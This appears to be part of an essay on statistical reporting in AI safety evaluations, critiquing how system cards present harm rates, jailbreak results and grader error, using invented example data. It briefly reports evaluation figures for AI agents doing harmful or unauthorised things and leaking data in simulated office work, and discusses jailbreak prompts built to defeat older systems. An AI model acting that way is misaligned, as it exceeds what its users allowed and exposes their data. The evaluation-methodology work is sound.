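> On 200 prompts from 20 scenarios, the grader marked 12% of A's answers and 18% of B's as harmful. The paired difference is −6.0 percentage points (standard error 6.0; 95% interval −18.6 to 6.6, clustered by scenario, t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom). The team chose this comparison in advance and made no others. Among answers that people also labelled, the grader correctly flagged 45 of 50 harmful answers from each system and wrongly flagged 3 of 100 safe answers from A and 4 of 100 from B.

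Readers can use the grader figures to judge whether grading errors could explain the difference between the systems. If the two systems were equally harmful and the grader caught the same share of harmful answers from each, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 7 points higher for B than for A to produce a 6-point difference. In the checks, the false-alarm rates differed by 1 point, although with samples of 100 the true difference could be somewhat larger.

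### How recent reports compare

BioDisclose follows most of this procedure. Zhu and colleagues had two people label 250 answers to check the automatic grader, which uses fixed rules rather than an AI system. The grader caught 91% of the answers that disclosed technical detail, and 85% of the answers it flagged did disclose it. But these figures pool all five systems, so we can't tell from them whether the grader was harsher on some systems than on others.

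Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 makes the target clear by listing the policy areas and languages and giving separate results for the system with and without the instructions used on Anthropic's website. The results table omits the number of prompts, any clusters and the paired differences, and it doesn't define the ±.

Fable 5.1's rate of harmless responses is 1.67 points lower than Opus 5's. Without pairing, the 95% interval for the difference (Fable 5.1 minus Opus 5) is −2.4 to −0.9 points if each ± is the half-width of a 95% interval, and −3.1 to −0.2 points if it is one standard error. Both intervals exclude zero, provided the ± already allows for related prompts.

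The grader is a bigger worry. Anthropic says that its grading is conservative, and that Fable 5.1 often refused the explicit request but then added practical detail meant to reduce harm. Many of the flagged answers discouraged drug use. If Fable 5.1 answers this way more often than Opus 5 does, part of the gap may come from how the grader treats such answers. The grader's error rate on each system would help settle this.

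The margins look wrong for scores near 100%. On child safety, Fable 5.1 scored 99.90% (± 0.15%), which would put the top of the interval at 100.05%. Several other systems scored 100% with no margin. A Wilson interval would avoid both problems.

The same card describes a test of influence operations with 16 scenarios and ten conversations per scenario, nearly the same design as the invented example. If the paired differences were as strongly correlated within scenarios as in that example, the 160 conversations would provide about as much information as 27 independent ones.

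Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 describes the model's election integrity results as slightly lower than those of Opus 5 "but within the margin of error". Readers need to know which margin that is. In the invented data, A's own interval is 7.5% to 16.5% and B's is 12.7% to 23.3%. These overlap by almost 4 points, yet the interval for the difference, paired by prompt, excludes zero. Overlap is a poor test even without pairing. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* notes that two 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006. It also proposes replacing error bars with a band that is solid across the 95% interval and fades towards the limits of the 99% and 99.9% intervals, so that readers don't treat the 95% limits as a sharp cutoff.

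OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) labels the brackets in its main jailbreak table as 95% confidence intervals, which is better than an unexplained ±. Elsewhere it says that a decline on image prompts about hate "is not statistically significant", without naming a test or giving an interval. A result can be non-significant and still be compatible with a large difference. The clustered result in the invented example isn't significant either, and its interval allows for A being anything from 18.6 points safer to 6.6 points more harmful.

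Another table in the card compares how often four systems did something harmful or unauthorised in simulated office work. It gives neither intervals nor the number of tasks. Without extra instructions about when to ask for confirmation, Astra misbehaved in 3.4% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 18.8%, a gap that would be convincing with only 100 independent tasks. With those instructions, Astra leaked data in 4.5% of cases and GPT-5.6 Terra in 4.6%. Detecting a true difference that small would take about 680,000 tasks per system without pairing. The table allows 48 comparisons between Astra and an older system, so a few small gaps in either direction would be unsurprising.

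OpenAI also says that it built the jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier systems, so their lower scores are expected. No interval can correct for that choice. In the invented data, keeping only the 36 prompts on which B failed would give harm rates of 50% for A and 100% for B. Keeping only the 24 on which A failed would give 100% for A and 75% for B, making A look worse even though its overall harm rate is lower. Collecting new answers would reduce this effect, since some of the original failures were due to chance, but wouldn't remove it. A developer that builds a test from an old system's failures should compare the old and new systems on prompts chosen without reference to either.
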